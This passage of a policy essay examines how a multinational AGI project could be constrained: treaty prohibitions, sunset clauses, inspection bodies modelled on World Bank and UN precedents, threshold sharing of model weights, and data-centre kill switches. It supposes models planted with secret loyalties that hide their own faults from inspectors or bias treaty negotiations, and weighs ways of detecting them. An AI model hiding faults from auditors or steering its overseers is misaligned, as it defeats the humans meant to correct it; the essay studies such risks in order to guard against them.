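Prohibitions in the treaty are the best protection against implied powers. In its WHO opinion, the International Court of Justice quoted an older ruling that an organization may exercise its functions fully as long as its statute "does not impose restrictions". If the treaty expressly forbids an act, the project can hardly argue that its purpose implies permission.

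MacAskill's draft already contains a prohibition of this kind, but in an odd place. Among the benefits for countries in good standing is a promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people. Countries that are not in good standing do not receive the benefits, so they might lose this protection when they most needed it. A separate article could avoid the problem:

> Neither the project nor its contractors may:
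>
> - train a model to favour a particular person, government or company;
> - attack another state or its computers, or help anyone else do so;
> - command soldiers or police;
> - extend the project's own term.
>
> No purpose, emergency or implied power permits these acts.

The first item would forbid some useful research, such as building disloyal models to test whether auditors can find them. The treaty could make an exception for test models that never leave an isolated laboratory, but two engineers planning a coup might then describe their altered model as a test. That excuse would be harder to use if researchers had to register test models with outside auditors before training them.

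The second item would stop the project from disabling a rival's data centre. It is less clear whether it would stop the project from secretly entering the rival's network to look for an illegal training run. Such a search could be useful for safety but might look much like the start of an attack. The founders should decide beforehand whether to allow it, because otherwise the project would probably make that decision itself.

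People who want to abuse a project will also look for methods missing from the list of forbidden acts. The article would not stop the project from buying newspapers or giving delegates slanted advice. The list therefore works best alongside a narrow purpose clause, which can bar acts the drafters forgot to forbid.

The founders would also have to choose a remedy. Annulment works well for a bill like Meroni's, because the company no longer has to pay, but it comes too late for a model whose weights are already on the internet. For irreversible acts, the treaty could require a tribunal's permission in advance, though shutting down a dangerous model should not need it. If the judges missed their deadline, the project would not be allowed to proceed.

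### The interim arrangement

Under MacAskill's treaty, members must replace the interim terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI arrived in 2043, they would have only two years.

MacAskill and Hadshar argue in their note on world government that nobody knows how to design a good government for a world with superintelligence, and that people will do better after more thought and with AI's help. They also want each country's share of the votes to stay fixed, because otherwise a country could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. Forethought acknowledges that fixed shares could eventually become very disproportionate, and that a renegotiation could correct this.

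Intelsat's members did eventually agree on permanent terms, but three features of the AGI draft make a repeat less likely. The first is that its five-year period starts only once AGI is achieved. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. A system might do nearly all AI research while plumbers still cost less than robots, so an intelligence explosion could be well under way before the five years started.

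The draft also does not specify what happens if the talks fail. The members might conclude that the project had lost its authority, or that the interim terms continued until the members agreed on new ones. The project and any member happy with the existing terms would presumably favour the second reading. With 52% of the votes, the US could block a replacement.

Finally, the project's own models would probably advise the members during the talks. If the models had secret loyalties, or merely reflected the staff's view that the project was indispensable, they could influence the terms in the project's favour.

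The main objection to any expiry date is that the project may be strong enough to ignore it. MacAskill and Hadshar themselves describe a scenario in which the project alone would choose whether to give power back. If the project's largest data centre doubled in power every seven months, the recent rate that Epoch AI measured, it would become about 380 times more powerful in the five years after AGI, even without better algorithms. By the expiry date, the organization that members were asking to give up power would be very different from the one they had signed the treaty with.

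An expiry date would still have some value, because officials, suppliers and soldiers would know exactly when the project's orders stopped being lawful, which could help them refuse together. A director who stayed on for an extra month would be in obvious breach, which might never be true of one who slowly expanded the project's powers. But their refusal matters only while the project still needs them, so the date would probably have to come before AGI.

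### Three ways to end it

The simplest rule is automatic expiry, as in the Coal and Steel Community. The project ends without a vote, so its managers cannot keep it going by persuading a few governments to delay. Willing members could sign a new treaty, but they would have to negotiate it while the old one ran out. The expiry date could also fall at a bad time, such as when China was close to building AGI.

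Renewal by supermajority lets members keep a useful project, but it gives power to any minority large enough to block the vote. If renewal followed the rule for major decisions in MacAskill's outline, any four founders could end the project, and so could the US alone. The US might threaten to do so unless it got better terms, because it could carry on with the data centres on its territory. Frequent renewals would also increase the risk of the project ending. If each had a 90% chance of success, the project would have only a 59% chance of surviving five in a row.

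The opposite default, continuing the project unless a supermajority ends it, would prevent a few discontented members from closing a useful body, but it would also make a harmful one harder to close. Five founders might be convinced that the project had become dangerous and still be unable to close it, and the US could keep it running even if all eight others objected.

The third approach ties the limit to what the AI can do. For example, the project might have to stop training stronger models once AI led half of its research, and continue only if the members agreed. Elapsed time may be a poor measure of danger, since the AI-led share of Anthropic's research rose steeply in six months of 2026. Unlike a five-year term, a capability limit could respond to such a rise. But the project would have a reason to understate that share, and engineers could reasonably disagree about what it means for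 AI to "lead" research. Outside testers would need access to the project's records, and a fixed date would be a useful backup in case they missed something.

The table assumes that every vote requires two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders.

| Rule | Five founders want to continue, four do not | Four founders want to continue, five do not | What the US can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
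| Automatic expiry | Ends | Ends | Nothing under the treaty |
| Ends unless members renew it | Ends | Ends | End it |
| Continues unless members end it | Continues | Continues | Keep it going |
| Pauses at a capability limit unless members agree | Pauses | Pauses | Keep it paused |

A pause is less drastic than ending the project, which makes it a better default for a divided board. A sunset clause could combine it with a short term:

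> The project's authority to train new models ends two years after this treaty takes effect, or when AI leads half of its research, whichever comes first. The members may renew it for one year at a time, with two-thirds of the votes and the support of six founding members. Without renewal, the project may only run models the members have already approved, test them and keep their weights secure.

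Under this clause, a deadlock would not take AI away from hospitals that relied on it, and four founders could force a pause but not a collapse. At the growth rate Epoch AI found, the largest data centre would become only about three times more powerful during each one-year renewal, so the organization would have changed less each time. The US might still leave rather than accept a pause while a competitor caught up. If the ban on outside training continued during a long pause, the members would be enforcing a monopoly for a project that was no longer developing anything.

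The founders would also need to decide who got the models if the project ended completely. MacAskill's draft gives ownership of the models to the project itself and does not say who would own them afterwards. Half of the project's data centres would be in the US, so the American government would be in a strong position if it kept what was on its territory. Before the Coal and Steel Community expired, its members agreed who would receive its assets. The founders might prefer to agree to delete the model weights, although they could never be certain that nobody had kept a copy.

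## Inspection panels, ombudsmen and parliamentary assemblies

Nobody can enforce a treaty limit without first learning that the project has crossed it. Courts usually wait for someone to bring them evidence, so many international organizations also have a separate body that looks for wrongdoing or hears complaints from people who cannot sue. Five questions give a good idea of what such a body can do:

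1. Who appoints the overseers and pays them?
2. What can they see?
3. Who can bring them a case?
4. Do their findings bind anyone?
5. Can they stop an action that is under way?

The table applies these questions to six bodies. The Inspection Panel and the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) hear complaints about World Bank Group projects. The Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) audits and investigates the UN. An Ombudsperson reviews the Security Council's list of people and groups linked to al-Qaida and Islamic State. The parliamentary assemblies of the Council of Europe and NATO consist of members of national parliaments.

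| Body | Who appoints and pays | What it can see | Who can bring a case | Do findings bind? | Can it stop an action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection Panel | World Bank's board | Bank files and staff | Two or more people affected by a project | No | No |
| CAO | World Bank Group's boards | IFC files and staff | Anyone a project may harm, or CAO itself | No | No |
| OIOS | Secretary-General and General Assembly; some money from the programmes it audits | All UN records | Anyone, or OIOS itself | No | No |
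| Ombudsperson | Secretary-General; UN budget | What governments agree to share | Anyone on the list | Usually, in effect | No |
| Council of Europe assembly | National parliaments; member states | Mostly public or volunteered information | Its own members | Mostly no | No |
| NATO assembly | National parliaments | What NATO and governments share | Its own members | No | No |

None of the six can order an organization to stop what it is doing, though some have persuaded one to stop. In 1995, for example, the World Bank dropped the Arun III dam in Nepal after the Inspection Panel's first investigation.

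### The World Bank Inspection Panel

In 1985 the World Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river, whose reservoir would force at least 100,000 people from their homes. After years of protest, the Bank commissioned an independent review from Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme. Morse's team reported in 1992 that the Bank had broken its own rules on resettlement and the environment. The board voted to continue anyway, and the lending ended only when India gave up the rest of the loan in 1993. Later that year the board created the Inspection Panel. Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, two law professors who helped establish the panel, write in Inter Press Service's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026) that it was the first such body at any international organization.

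A case at the World Bank's Inspection Panel begins when people complain that the Bank has harmed them, or might harm them, by breaking its own policies. Managers reply, and the Panel checks whether the complaint meets its criteria. The Panel then needs the board's approval to investigate. If it finds a breach, managers write an action plan for the board to approve, and the Panel may not recommend remedies. The Panel's three members serve single five-year terms, according to Devex's *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank*, so they don't need to please anyone to be reappointed. But the board decides whether they may investigate a project, and it has usually approved the loan for that project.

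The Inspection Panel's *Cases Receipt* lists 192 complaints from 58 countries. The Panel registered 133 of them and investigated 43, or 22% of the total. That percentage is not a success rate, because some complaints fell outside the Panel's remit and managers may have settled others early.

In 2025, the World Bank Group's boards hired a two-person task force to consider merging the Group's oversight bodies. Its *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) found the bodies effective overall and the Panel's investigations highly professional. However, the Panel's criteria for accepting complaints were stricter than those at comparable banks, and borrowers did not have to tell local people that the Panel existed. Many people near a project don't know that the World Bank helped pay for it.

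Follow-up is also weak. In 2020 the board let the Panel recommend independent checks on whether managers had carried out an action plan. The Panel first recommended one in the year to June 2025, for a case in Togo, according to its *Agility and Resilience During Change*. Otherwise managers report on their own progress twice a year, most recently in the World Bank's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025).

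### How the IFC's board overruled its watchdog

CAO oversees the Bank Group's work with private companies, including the IFC's loans, and has stronger formal powers. It can start a case itself, investigate without the board's approval, recommend remedies and monitor what managers do about them. CAO handled 63 cases in the year to June 2025. It reported that IFC action plans had adopted 88% of its recommendations, but only 17% of project-level actions were complete (CAO 2025). That gap is large, though some of the plans may have been recent.

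In 2022, 18 Cambodians complained about lenders that the International Finance Corporation (IFC) had financed. ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026) describes how IFC managers tried to stop the investigation in 2023, arguing that it was outside the mandate of the IFC's watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO). They later withdrew the objection. In a 142-page report to the board in October 2025, CAO concluded that the IFC had broken its own sustainability policy and that borrowers had suffered as a result. Managers replied that the policy did not apply to microfinance (small loans to poor people).

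The board took the managers' side in June 2026. IFC (2026) published the board's statement that there had been "no policy noncompliance", along with a plan to help the 18 complainants. CAO's director general resigned the next day. Ferretti (2026) wrote in *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti* that she had decided to leave "in the wake of the Board's decision". On 6 July, CAO (2026) announced that the board had ordered it to suspend its other cases about consumer protection in microfinance, nine in Cambodia and one in Rwanda, and to accept no new ones until the board had discussed the policy.

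The board may have been right about what the policy covers. But it decided the question after reading an unfavourable report, and no independent judge reviewed its decision. Similarly, if inspectors found that a training run had broken an AGI project's safety rules, the project's board could decide that the rules did not apply to that kind of model.

The decision may also weaken the IFC's defence against lawsuits. The task force notes in its draft that oversight bodies help support the Bank Group's legal immunity, presumably because judges are more willing to accept immunity if victims can complain elsewhere. *Statement on CAO Cambodia Microfinance* (Both ENDS, 2026) argues that CAO can no longer credibly protect the IFC from liability if the board can reject its policy case by case. American judges dismissed *Jam v. IFC* for other reasons, though, so the decision may not have this effect.

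World Bank (2026) announced on 9 June that the Bank Group would merge the Inspection Panel, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) and a separate dispute resolution service into one body, under a director general who would report directly to the boards. Bradlow and Hunter had recommended keeping a three-member panel for investigations, because three people can resist pressure better than one. The Bretton Woods Project complains in *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) that the boards approved the merger before anyone had written the new body's rules, and published the task force's final report only afterwards. In July the Panel's chair, Ibrahim Pam, also became acting head of CAO (Dabang, *Nigeria's Ibrahim Pam Named Acting Head Of World Bank Accountability Office*, 2026).

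### The UN's internal auditors

The UN General Assembly created the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) in 1994, partly because the United States was threatening to withhold money from the UN. The head of OIOS serves a single five-year term, and the Secretary-General can dismiss them only for cause and with the Assembly's approval. OIOS can open an investigation without anyone's permission and can see any UN record.

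The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) got some of its money from the programmes it audited. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office warned that this let managers influence what the auditors examined. This had already happened in the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to buy food and medicine. OIOS had proposed a broader review of the programme's risks, but the programme's managers refused to pay for it. An independent inquiry later found that Saddam Hussein's government had collected about $1.8 billion from the programme in kickbacks and illegal surcharges.

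Formal protection did not prevent conflict between OIOS, the UN's internal oversight office, and the Secretary-General. In 2010 its departing head, Inga-Britt Ahlenius, accused Ban Ki-moon of undermining the office, partly by blocking her choice of chief investigator. Ban's aides answered that she had not followed the rules on considering women for the post.

An AGI treaty could avoid the funding problem by having members pay a fixed share of the project's budget directly to the auditors. Half a percent of the $1 trillion that MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost would be $5 billion, compared with CAO's budget of about $15 million.

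### How the Kadi judgments strengthened an ombudsperson

In October 2001 the Security Council's sanctions committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people associated with al-Qaida. Every UN member had to freeze his assets, although he had received no hearing and had not seen the evidence. The European Union did so through its own regulation, which Kadi challenged in the EU's courts.

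In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi. The court held that the EU had to respect his rights to a hearing and to judicial review even when it was carrying out a UN decision, but it did not claim any authority over the Security Council. European governments now risked having to disobey either the Security Council or the court. In December 2009 the Security Council created the Ombudsperson, to whom people on the list could appeal.

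At first the Ombudsperson could only present the facts and arguments to the sanctions committee, where any one of the 15 members could keep a name on the list. In 2010 a lower EU court ruled for Kadi again and found the procedure inadequate. In June 2011 the Security Council let the Ombudsperson recommend removing a name. The removal takes effect 60 days after the committee has considered the case, unless all 15 members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the matter to the Council. The committee removed Kadi in 2012, and the Court of Justice upheld his victory in 2013.

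The new default made the Ombudsperson much more powerful. In its first decade or so, the office handled roughly a hundred requests, most of which ended in removal, and the committee did not overturn any recommendation to remove someone. But the post stood empty for almost a year from 2017, and Daniel Kipfer Fasciati resigned from it in 2021, complaining that it lacked institutional independence. The Ombudsperson also depends on governments to volunteer secret evidence, and reviews only one of the Council's many sanctions lists.

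European courts could influence the Security Council because it needed European governments to freeze the assets. A joint AGI project would likewise need its members to enforce the ban on outside training. A company that challenged the ban in a national court might push the project to create a fair system of review, even though the court could not judge the project directly. But this pressure can be slow, as Kadi spent eleven years on the list, and it would have little effect on what the project did inside its own data centres.

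### Parliamentary assemblies

Delegates on a project's board would represent governments, which seldom want to publicize their own failures. Opposition parties in parliaments have more reason to look for those failures.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization with 46 member states, has an assembly of 306 national parliamentarians. They cannot pass binding laws, but they elect the judges of the European Court of Human Rights and can refuse to seat a country's delegation. In 2006 and 2007 one member, the Swiss senator Dick Marty, investigated the CIA's secret prisons for the assembly, though he could not compel witnesses. He concluded from flight records and confidential sources that Poland and Romania had hosted such prisons, and the court later reached the same conclusion.

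The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has been vulnerable to pressure and corruption. It suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and restored them in 2019, two years after Russia stopped paying its dues. In 2018 an independent inquiry found strong grounds to suspect that some members had taken bribes to favour Azerbaijan.

NATO's Parliamentary Assembly is weaker. It is legally separate from NATO, and the alliance's founding treaty does not mention it. Its members debate and make recommendations, and NATO's secretary general replies. The members have more power at home, where their parliaments vote on defence budgets and on admitting new allies.

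Schimmelfennig, Winzen and colleagues compared international parliaments around the world in *The Rise of International Parliaments* (2020) and found that most have at best a consultative role. They argue that governments create these parliaments mainly to make an organization look democratic, and keep them weak to avoid real constraints. Organizations with broad purposes and extensive authority are the most likely to have a parliament. The European Parliament is a rare exception because it can reject laws and budgets, but its predecessor in the Coal and Steel Community never used its power to dismiss the executive.

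The founders of an AGI project would have the same reasons to create an assembly and give it little to do. The assembly could restrain the project if the treaty required its consent to the annual budget, though the United States might not accept that. A more modest plan would let a few members of each national parliament, including some from the opposition, read the same secret reports as the board. They could then advise their colleagues at home, who would vote on the project's funding.

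### Secrecy

An AGI project would have much stronger reasons for secrecy than a development bank, because someone might steal the model's weights. But secrecy rules can also keep overseers from learning about a failed safety test or an unauthorized use of the model.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid its work from nearly everyone who might have questioned it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and that they learned very little about it. Vice-President Harry Truman found out only after he became president, following Franklin Roosevelt's death in April 1945. The United States bombed Hiroshima less than four months later.

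Truman had nearly found out sooner. As a senator he led a committee that looked for waste in military spending, and in 1943 its investigators asked about an expensive, unexplained plant in Washington state. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked Truman to drop the matter, and he did. The plant was making plutonium, so Stimson had a real secret to protect. But Truman could not check that, and he would presumably also have agreed if Stimson had been hiding fraud.

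Inspectors with security clearances could avoid much of this conflict. They could read the logs and query the models inside the data centres, without taking away a copy of the weights or anything else. But whoever grants the clearances can keep out critics. If the American government alone granted them, it would have a veto over the inspectors. A committee from several founding states could grant them instead, with a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal.

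The treaty should also set a date for publishing each report and allow redactions only of details that would help someone steal or copy a model. ICIJ found that the IFC's board had held back a critical CAO report on a Liberian rubber company for more than a year. Publication also helps outsiders bring complaints. Someone wrongly denied a bank loan, for example, might not otherwise know that the project's AI had made the decision.

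### Inspectors for an AGI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* sets out a plan for a project run by the US government, and parts of the plan would suit a joint project. Internal auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A separate risk-monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe before each major step, such as starting a training run or using a new model inside the project. The people who manage the risks would not make these estimates, because they might be tempted to justify decisions they had already made.

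The auditors might resemble the special inspectors general the United States appointed to monitor particular programmes, such as the reconstruction of Afghanistan. American inspectors general report to Congress as well as to the agency they examine. A joint project would have no congress, so its director could more easily ignore or replace auditors who worked for the project. It would be safer if the members appointed the auditors for a single long term, by a vote that no founder could win or block alone.

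The plan would give the board the same access to data centres, information and staff as the contractors who work there, and inspectors would need this too. The right to see every document is of little use if nobody on the inspection team can interpret the training data or run an experiment on the model. Inspectors should be able to use the strongest models as soon as the project's own researchers can, with the same tools and enough computing power to run their own tests.

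Oversight bodies for a joint AGI project would also have to be much faster than existing ones. The Cambodian case took more than four years from complaint to board decision, and an intelligence explosion might be over long before such a case ended. *Safety Features* proposes requiring reports at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. For emergencies, it recommends a system like the one American agencies use for urgent intelligence. In that system's first year, the time urgent messages took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

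Under the plan, any technical employee could halt a training run immediately, but longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. Moving to the next stage would require a supermajority of the board, so the project would stay at its current stage if the board were divided. Similarly, one inspector on a joint project might be able to pause a run for a day, and three from different countries might be able to pause it for two weeks, after which the board would have to vote to restart it. Ten one-day false alarms a year would take up less than 3% of the project's time. The longer pauses would be more open to abuse, for example by a government that wanted concessions.

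Even very good inspectors would need AI. The Panel and CAO have roughly one employee for each open case, while an AGI project might generate more research in a day than a thousand people could read. Under an exclusive mandate, only the project could supply the most capable AI, and a tampered model might hide its own faults. Inspectors could run an approved model on their own computers, where the project's staff could not change it or see the inspectors' questions. To test the model, they could also plant known faults in the records. If it found 180 out of 200, they would know that it missed about 10% of faults like those, but not whether someone had trained it to overlook a particular kind.

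Models that private companies trained before the ban would be a more independent check, but they would become less useful each year as the project's own models improved. The treaty could let the inspectors train new models, but the inspectors would then control frontier AI themselves and would also need oversight.

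## Splitting control of models and computers among members

Treaty limits, courts and inspectors restrain a joint project only if the people who control its computers obey them. Some designs would instead make misuse physically difficult by requiring help from several member states to unlock the model or keep the data centres running.

Under MacAskill's outline for Forethought, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the nine founding states, six of which would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The leaders of all nine would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. These measures would guard against an American takeover, but his draft treaty omits both and keeps only the rule that half the computing power must be on American territory.

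### How to divide a key

In threshold control, a set number of key-holders must agree before anyone can use a system. The cryptographer Adi Shamir described a way to do this in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests in a footnote using this method, or something similar, for the model weights.

The weights are a huge file, so the simplest approach is to encrypt them with a secret number, called a key, and divide only the key. Suppose the key is 7 and any two members should be able to recover it. The project picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each member a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two members can draw the line through their points and find the key where it crosses the axis, but one member alone can't, because a line through a single point could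 cross the axis anywhere.

To require six members, the project uses a curve with six unknown numbers, y = a₀ + a₁x + … + a₅x⁵, where a₀ is the key. Six points determine the curve. With five points, a₀ could still be any number. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic that prevents members from narrowing down the possibilities.)

If k of n key-holders must agree, any n − k + 1 of them can block a decision. Shamir pointed out that k and n can be chosen so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can stop it.

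### Six to start or six to stop

In MacAskill's design, nine founders each hold a share of the key, and any six shares unlock the weights. Any four founders can therefore keep the weights locked, and the United States would need five partners to unlock them. The project could lose three shares and still recover the weights.

Bostrom describes a way to control the computers rather than the weights. He has an American company in mind, but a joint project could use the same method. Several countries each hold a key and use it to sign messages, which they send to the American data centres at regular intervals. The data centres keep running only while enough messages arrive. In his example, no country could stop them alone, but any two-thirds of the key-holders could. With nine key-holders, six would have to withhold their messages to stop the data centres, so four messages would keep them running.

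Requiring regular messages from members to keep the computers running is safer than giving members an off button. A government that seized a data centre could cut its cables to block a shutdown order, but cutting them would also block the messages, and the computers would shut down. If the messages were monthly, the government might have a month's use of the computers after the other members objected, but if they were hourly, a damaged undersea cable could halt the project by accident.

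The table shows how the threshold affects the risks of deadlock and misuse. It assumes that nine members decide independently and that each has a 10% chance of blocking a legitimate use, perhaps because it has lost its key, and a 10% chance of agreeing to an abuse.

| Members who must agree | Members who can block | Chance that a legitimate use fails | Chance that an abuse succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
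| 1 | 9 | Almost 0 | 61% |
| 4 (Bostrom's example) | 6 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 (MacAskill's design) | 4 | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| 9 | 1 | 61% | Almost 0 |

Requiring all members to agree is the best protection against abuse, but it would make the project nearly unusable. In the International Association for Cryptologic Research's 2025 election, three trustees each held part of the key to the results, and all three parts were needed so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost their part, and the association had to cancel the result, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* reports that the association will now require only two of the three parts. It can then still decrypt the results if one part is lost, but two dishonest trustees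 could break the system.

### Members who act together

In practice, members would not decide independently. The Five Eyes allies would hold five of the nine keys in MacAskill's design, so they could unlock the weights if any one of the other four founders (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) agreed.

With Bostrom's thresholds, the four founders outside the Five Eyes could not stop the Five Eyes, because five messages would still arrive and only four are needed. Taking away the American key would not help, since Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could send the four messages themselves. If the data centres needed six messages instead, the other four founders could halt the data centres by acting together. The founders should therefore choose the threshold based on which countries are likely to side with each other, as well as how many there are.

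### When the model is running

Chips can run a model only after its weights are decrypted. Once six founders have agreed to decrypt them, a usable copy exists in a building on some country's territory, and that country's soldiers could enter while the model is running.

Some AI chips offer partial protection by keeping data encrypted until it reaches the chip. This works better against a dishonest employee than against a government that can take the machines apart. In 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from protected server processors by tapping the connection to memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

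The project could also run each model across two countries, with half the weights in each, so that neither had a complete copy. This would be slow, because models write roughly one word at a time and signals would have to cross the Atlantic and return for each word. Light takes about 0.06 seconds to travel 6,000 kilometres and back through optical fibre, so each conversation could run at no more than about 16 words a second. That may be acceptable for many uses, but training a model this way would be much harder. A country that seized its half could also try to train a replacement for the missing half, since it would have seen the data sent to and from that half.

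Dividing the current weights does nothing about copies that already exist. Engineers need working copies during training, and backups of earlier versions might remain with the contractor. Someone might also steal the weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to prevent theft by determined states. Members could therefore never be sure they had accounted for every copy.

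### Half the data centres in the United States

If the US seized the project's data centres on its territory, it would have as much of the project's computing power as the other eight founders combined. The others would have about 6% each if they divided their half equally, but the draft treaty does not require this. For example, the project could put the entire second half in Canada, leaving the other seven founders with no computing power on their territory.

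Bostrom argues that a government is less likely to confiscate a company's assets if important ones are abroad and out of its reach. Foreign governments could also seize the data centres on their own territory as a last resort. The US would then lose half the project's computers, but it would replace them in about seven months if it could expand the rest as fast as the largest data centre has recently grown.

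The US might not have to wait that long, because it could take over private data centres as well. Suppose the project owned half of the world's AI computing power, and three-quarters of the rest was in the US, roughly its present share. After a seizure, the US would control 62.5% of the world's AI computing power. Everyone else, including China, would have 37.5%.

The other founders would therefore have a real check only if they acted together quickly and the US had no complete copy of the weights. The second condition is harder to meet because the project would want to use its American computers, which would normally mean decrypting the weights there. The project could avoid this by running its strongest models only in other countries, but the US would probably refuse because it had paid for half the project.

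### Kill switches and extortion

MacAskill does not specify whether one founder could use the kill switches alone. If one founder could, any of them could extract favours by threatening a shutdown. Suppose the project's chips cost $1 trillion and last five years. Each idle day would waste about $550 million, but a founder with 2% of the shares would bear only $11 million of that. A hostile state could also stop the whole project by stealing just one government's codes.

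Requiring four founders to agree would make extortion harder but would also make the switch slower to use in an emergency. A compromise would let one founder stop the computers for a few hours and require four to extend the halt.

MacAskill acknowledges in Forethought's footnotes that the US might not accept shared kill switches. In a milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own at any time. A small founder could then do much less damage by itself. However, if the fractions matched the founders' investments, the US would own about 78% of the chips and the other eight founders could destroy only about 22%. They could also do so only once, so they might hesitate until it was too late.

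Any kill switch also becomes harder to use as people come to rely on the AI. If hospitals and power grids needed the project's models, the members might tolerate a lot of misconduct before turning everything off. They would be more willing to use a switch that halted only new training, but that switch would not stop someone from attempting a coup with an existing model.

### What is technically ready

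Secret sharing is well established, and governments could use it now. But simple versions assemble the whole key in one place whenever members use it, and someone there could copy it. In threshold encryption, members decrypt the file jointly without ever assembling the key, though even if this works perfectly, the decrypted weights end up on somebody's computer. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) report that the American standards agency NIST was still working on standards for such methods, and that researchers still defined their security in different ways.

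Chips that won't run without enough signed messages are further from being ready. *Safety Features* lists controls built into AI chips among the technologies a project should explore and develop. A witness told Canadian parliamentarians that countries still needed to build the technical, institutional and legal capability to switch off advanced AI development, according to openparliament.ca.

A host government would have plenty of time and expertise to remove the controls. The US could also order American companies, which design most AI chips, to release software that ignored the missing messages. To avoid relying on an American promise again, the other founders would need to inspect the chip designs and approve every software update.

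### Several laboratories under one mandate

A project could also divide control by having several laboratories build separate models. Hausenloy and colleagues prefer a single facility for MAGIC, but they mention the alternative of a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories that each choose their own scientific direction. They warn that this would involve trade-offs with security and control. A reader's comment on Forethought's article about a single Western project supports a similar idea from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in which a coalition would develop several AGIs at the same time on separate computer clusters.

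Splitting control would restore some of the protections that an exclusive mandate removes. Engineers at one laboratory could test another's models for secret loyalties, and a director who corrupted one model would not control the rest. Members would also have a second source of advanced AI if they had to shut down a compromised model. But the laboratories would need separate managers and contractors, since one director could otherwise give them all the same instructions.

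Dividing the work would reduce the project's lead. If three laboratories split the computing power for a training run three times the usual size, as in MacAskill's plan, each could do only a run of the usual size. Separate laboratories would also give thieves more targets. Another reader of the same article imagines that hackers have a 50% chance of breaking into one central project. If they divided their effort among three separate projects and had a 33% chance of breaking into each, they would have about a 70% chance of breaking into at least one.

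Laboratories could save money by sharing pre-training, the most expensive step, in which a model first learns general patterns. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) suggests that "bridge powers", capable countries other than the US and China, pursue their own frontier AI efforts while sharing resources such as pre-training. But if someone planted a secret loyalty at that stage, every model the laboratories built from the shared one might inherit it.

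### Separating training from use

Hadshar and Davidson suggest in Forethought's article that many companies could adapt and sell the project's models. The project itself might even be limited to pre-training and safety testing, and would have to share models close to its best with the companies. A comment on the article describes a stricter version, in which the project would train base models, assess whether they could cause a catastrophe, and do only the further training that those two jobs required. More than five companies would turn the models into products, compete for customers and test whether each use was safe.

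The project then could not charge the public monopoly prices or use large profits for political lobbying. Only one organization would build stronger base models, so Western companies would not race each other to do it. A joint project could choose companies from several member countries, which would prevent any one government from controlling all the sales.

The comment acknowledges that it is still unclear whether the project's power could be limited in this way. One of its exceptions is a serious problem because it would let the project train AI agents to do AI research. During an intelligence explosion, those agents might be the most valuable AI in the world, and they would stay inside the project while the companies sold whatever the project chose to release.

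Access would also depend on a policy that the project could change. Cotton-Barratt objects in *AI centralization and the One Ring* that licensing models to many companies still leaves a single point of control, so someone must make sure the project keeps treating the companies equally. If the companies reach the models through the project's servers, the project can cut any of them off immediately, perhaps for criticizing the director or refusing a government's request.

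Giving the companies the weights would be much harder to reverse, though they would still depend on the project for newer models. It would also undo the protection gained by dividing the weights among governments. If each of five companies had a 5% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, there would be a 23% chance of at least one theft. The project could compromise by giving the companies older weights and keeping the newest ones under threshold control, but then the companies would be a weaker check on the project.

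### Multi-sovereign deterrence

Multi-sovereign deterrence, a 2026 proposal, would let member states shut down the project's computers in ways the project could not override. An international organization would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few remote sites and develop AI there. It would track chips from the factory to those sites and monitor all contact between its AI systems and the outside world. If a member broke the rules, the organization could cut off that member's access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. Harsher penalties would need more votes.

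The member states would have their own remote off-switches. The proposal suggests letting about 30% of the members use them together, though it allows for a threshold above 50%. With nine members, 30% means three, so seven would have to support keeping the computers on. This would make it hard for a majority to protect a dangerous project, even with the help of the organization's leaders. But on the assumptions in the earlier table, there would be about a 5% chance that three members would stop a legitimate use, compared with 0.8% in MacAskill's design. Three members could also demand more computing power by threatening a shutdown.

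If the switches failed, individual states could attack the data centres with missiles, which is why the sites would be far from cities. This last resort would not require working cryptography or trustworthy chips, but few countries could use it. The US could destroy a data centre in the Netherlands, but the Netherlands could hardly attack one in Texas. A country with nuclear weapons might also respond unpredictably to an attack.

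The proposal would have governments announce roughly when they might intervene, partly to pressure the US and China into joining. Its author is unsure whether this would do more good than harm.

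## The position of excluded states

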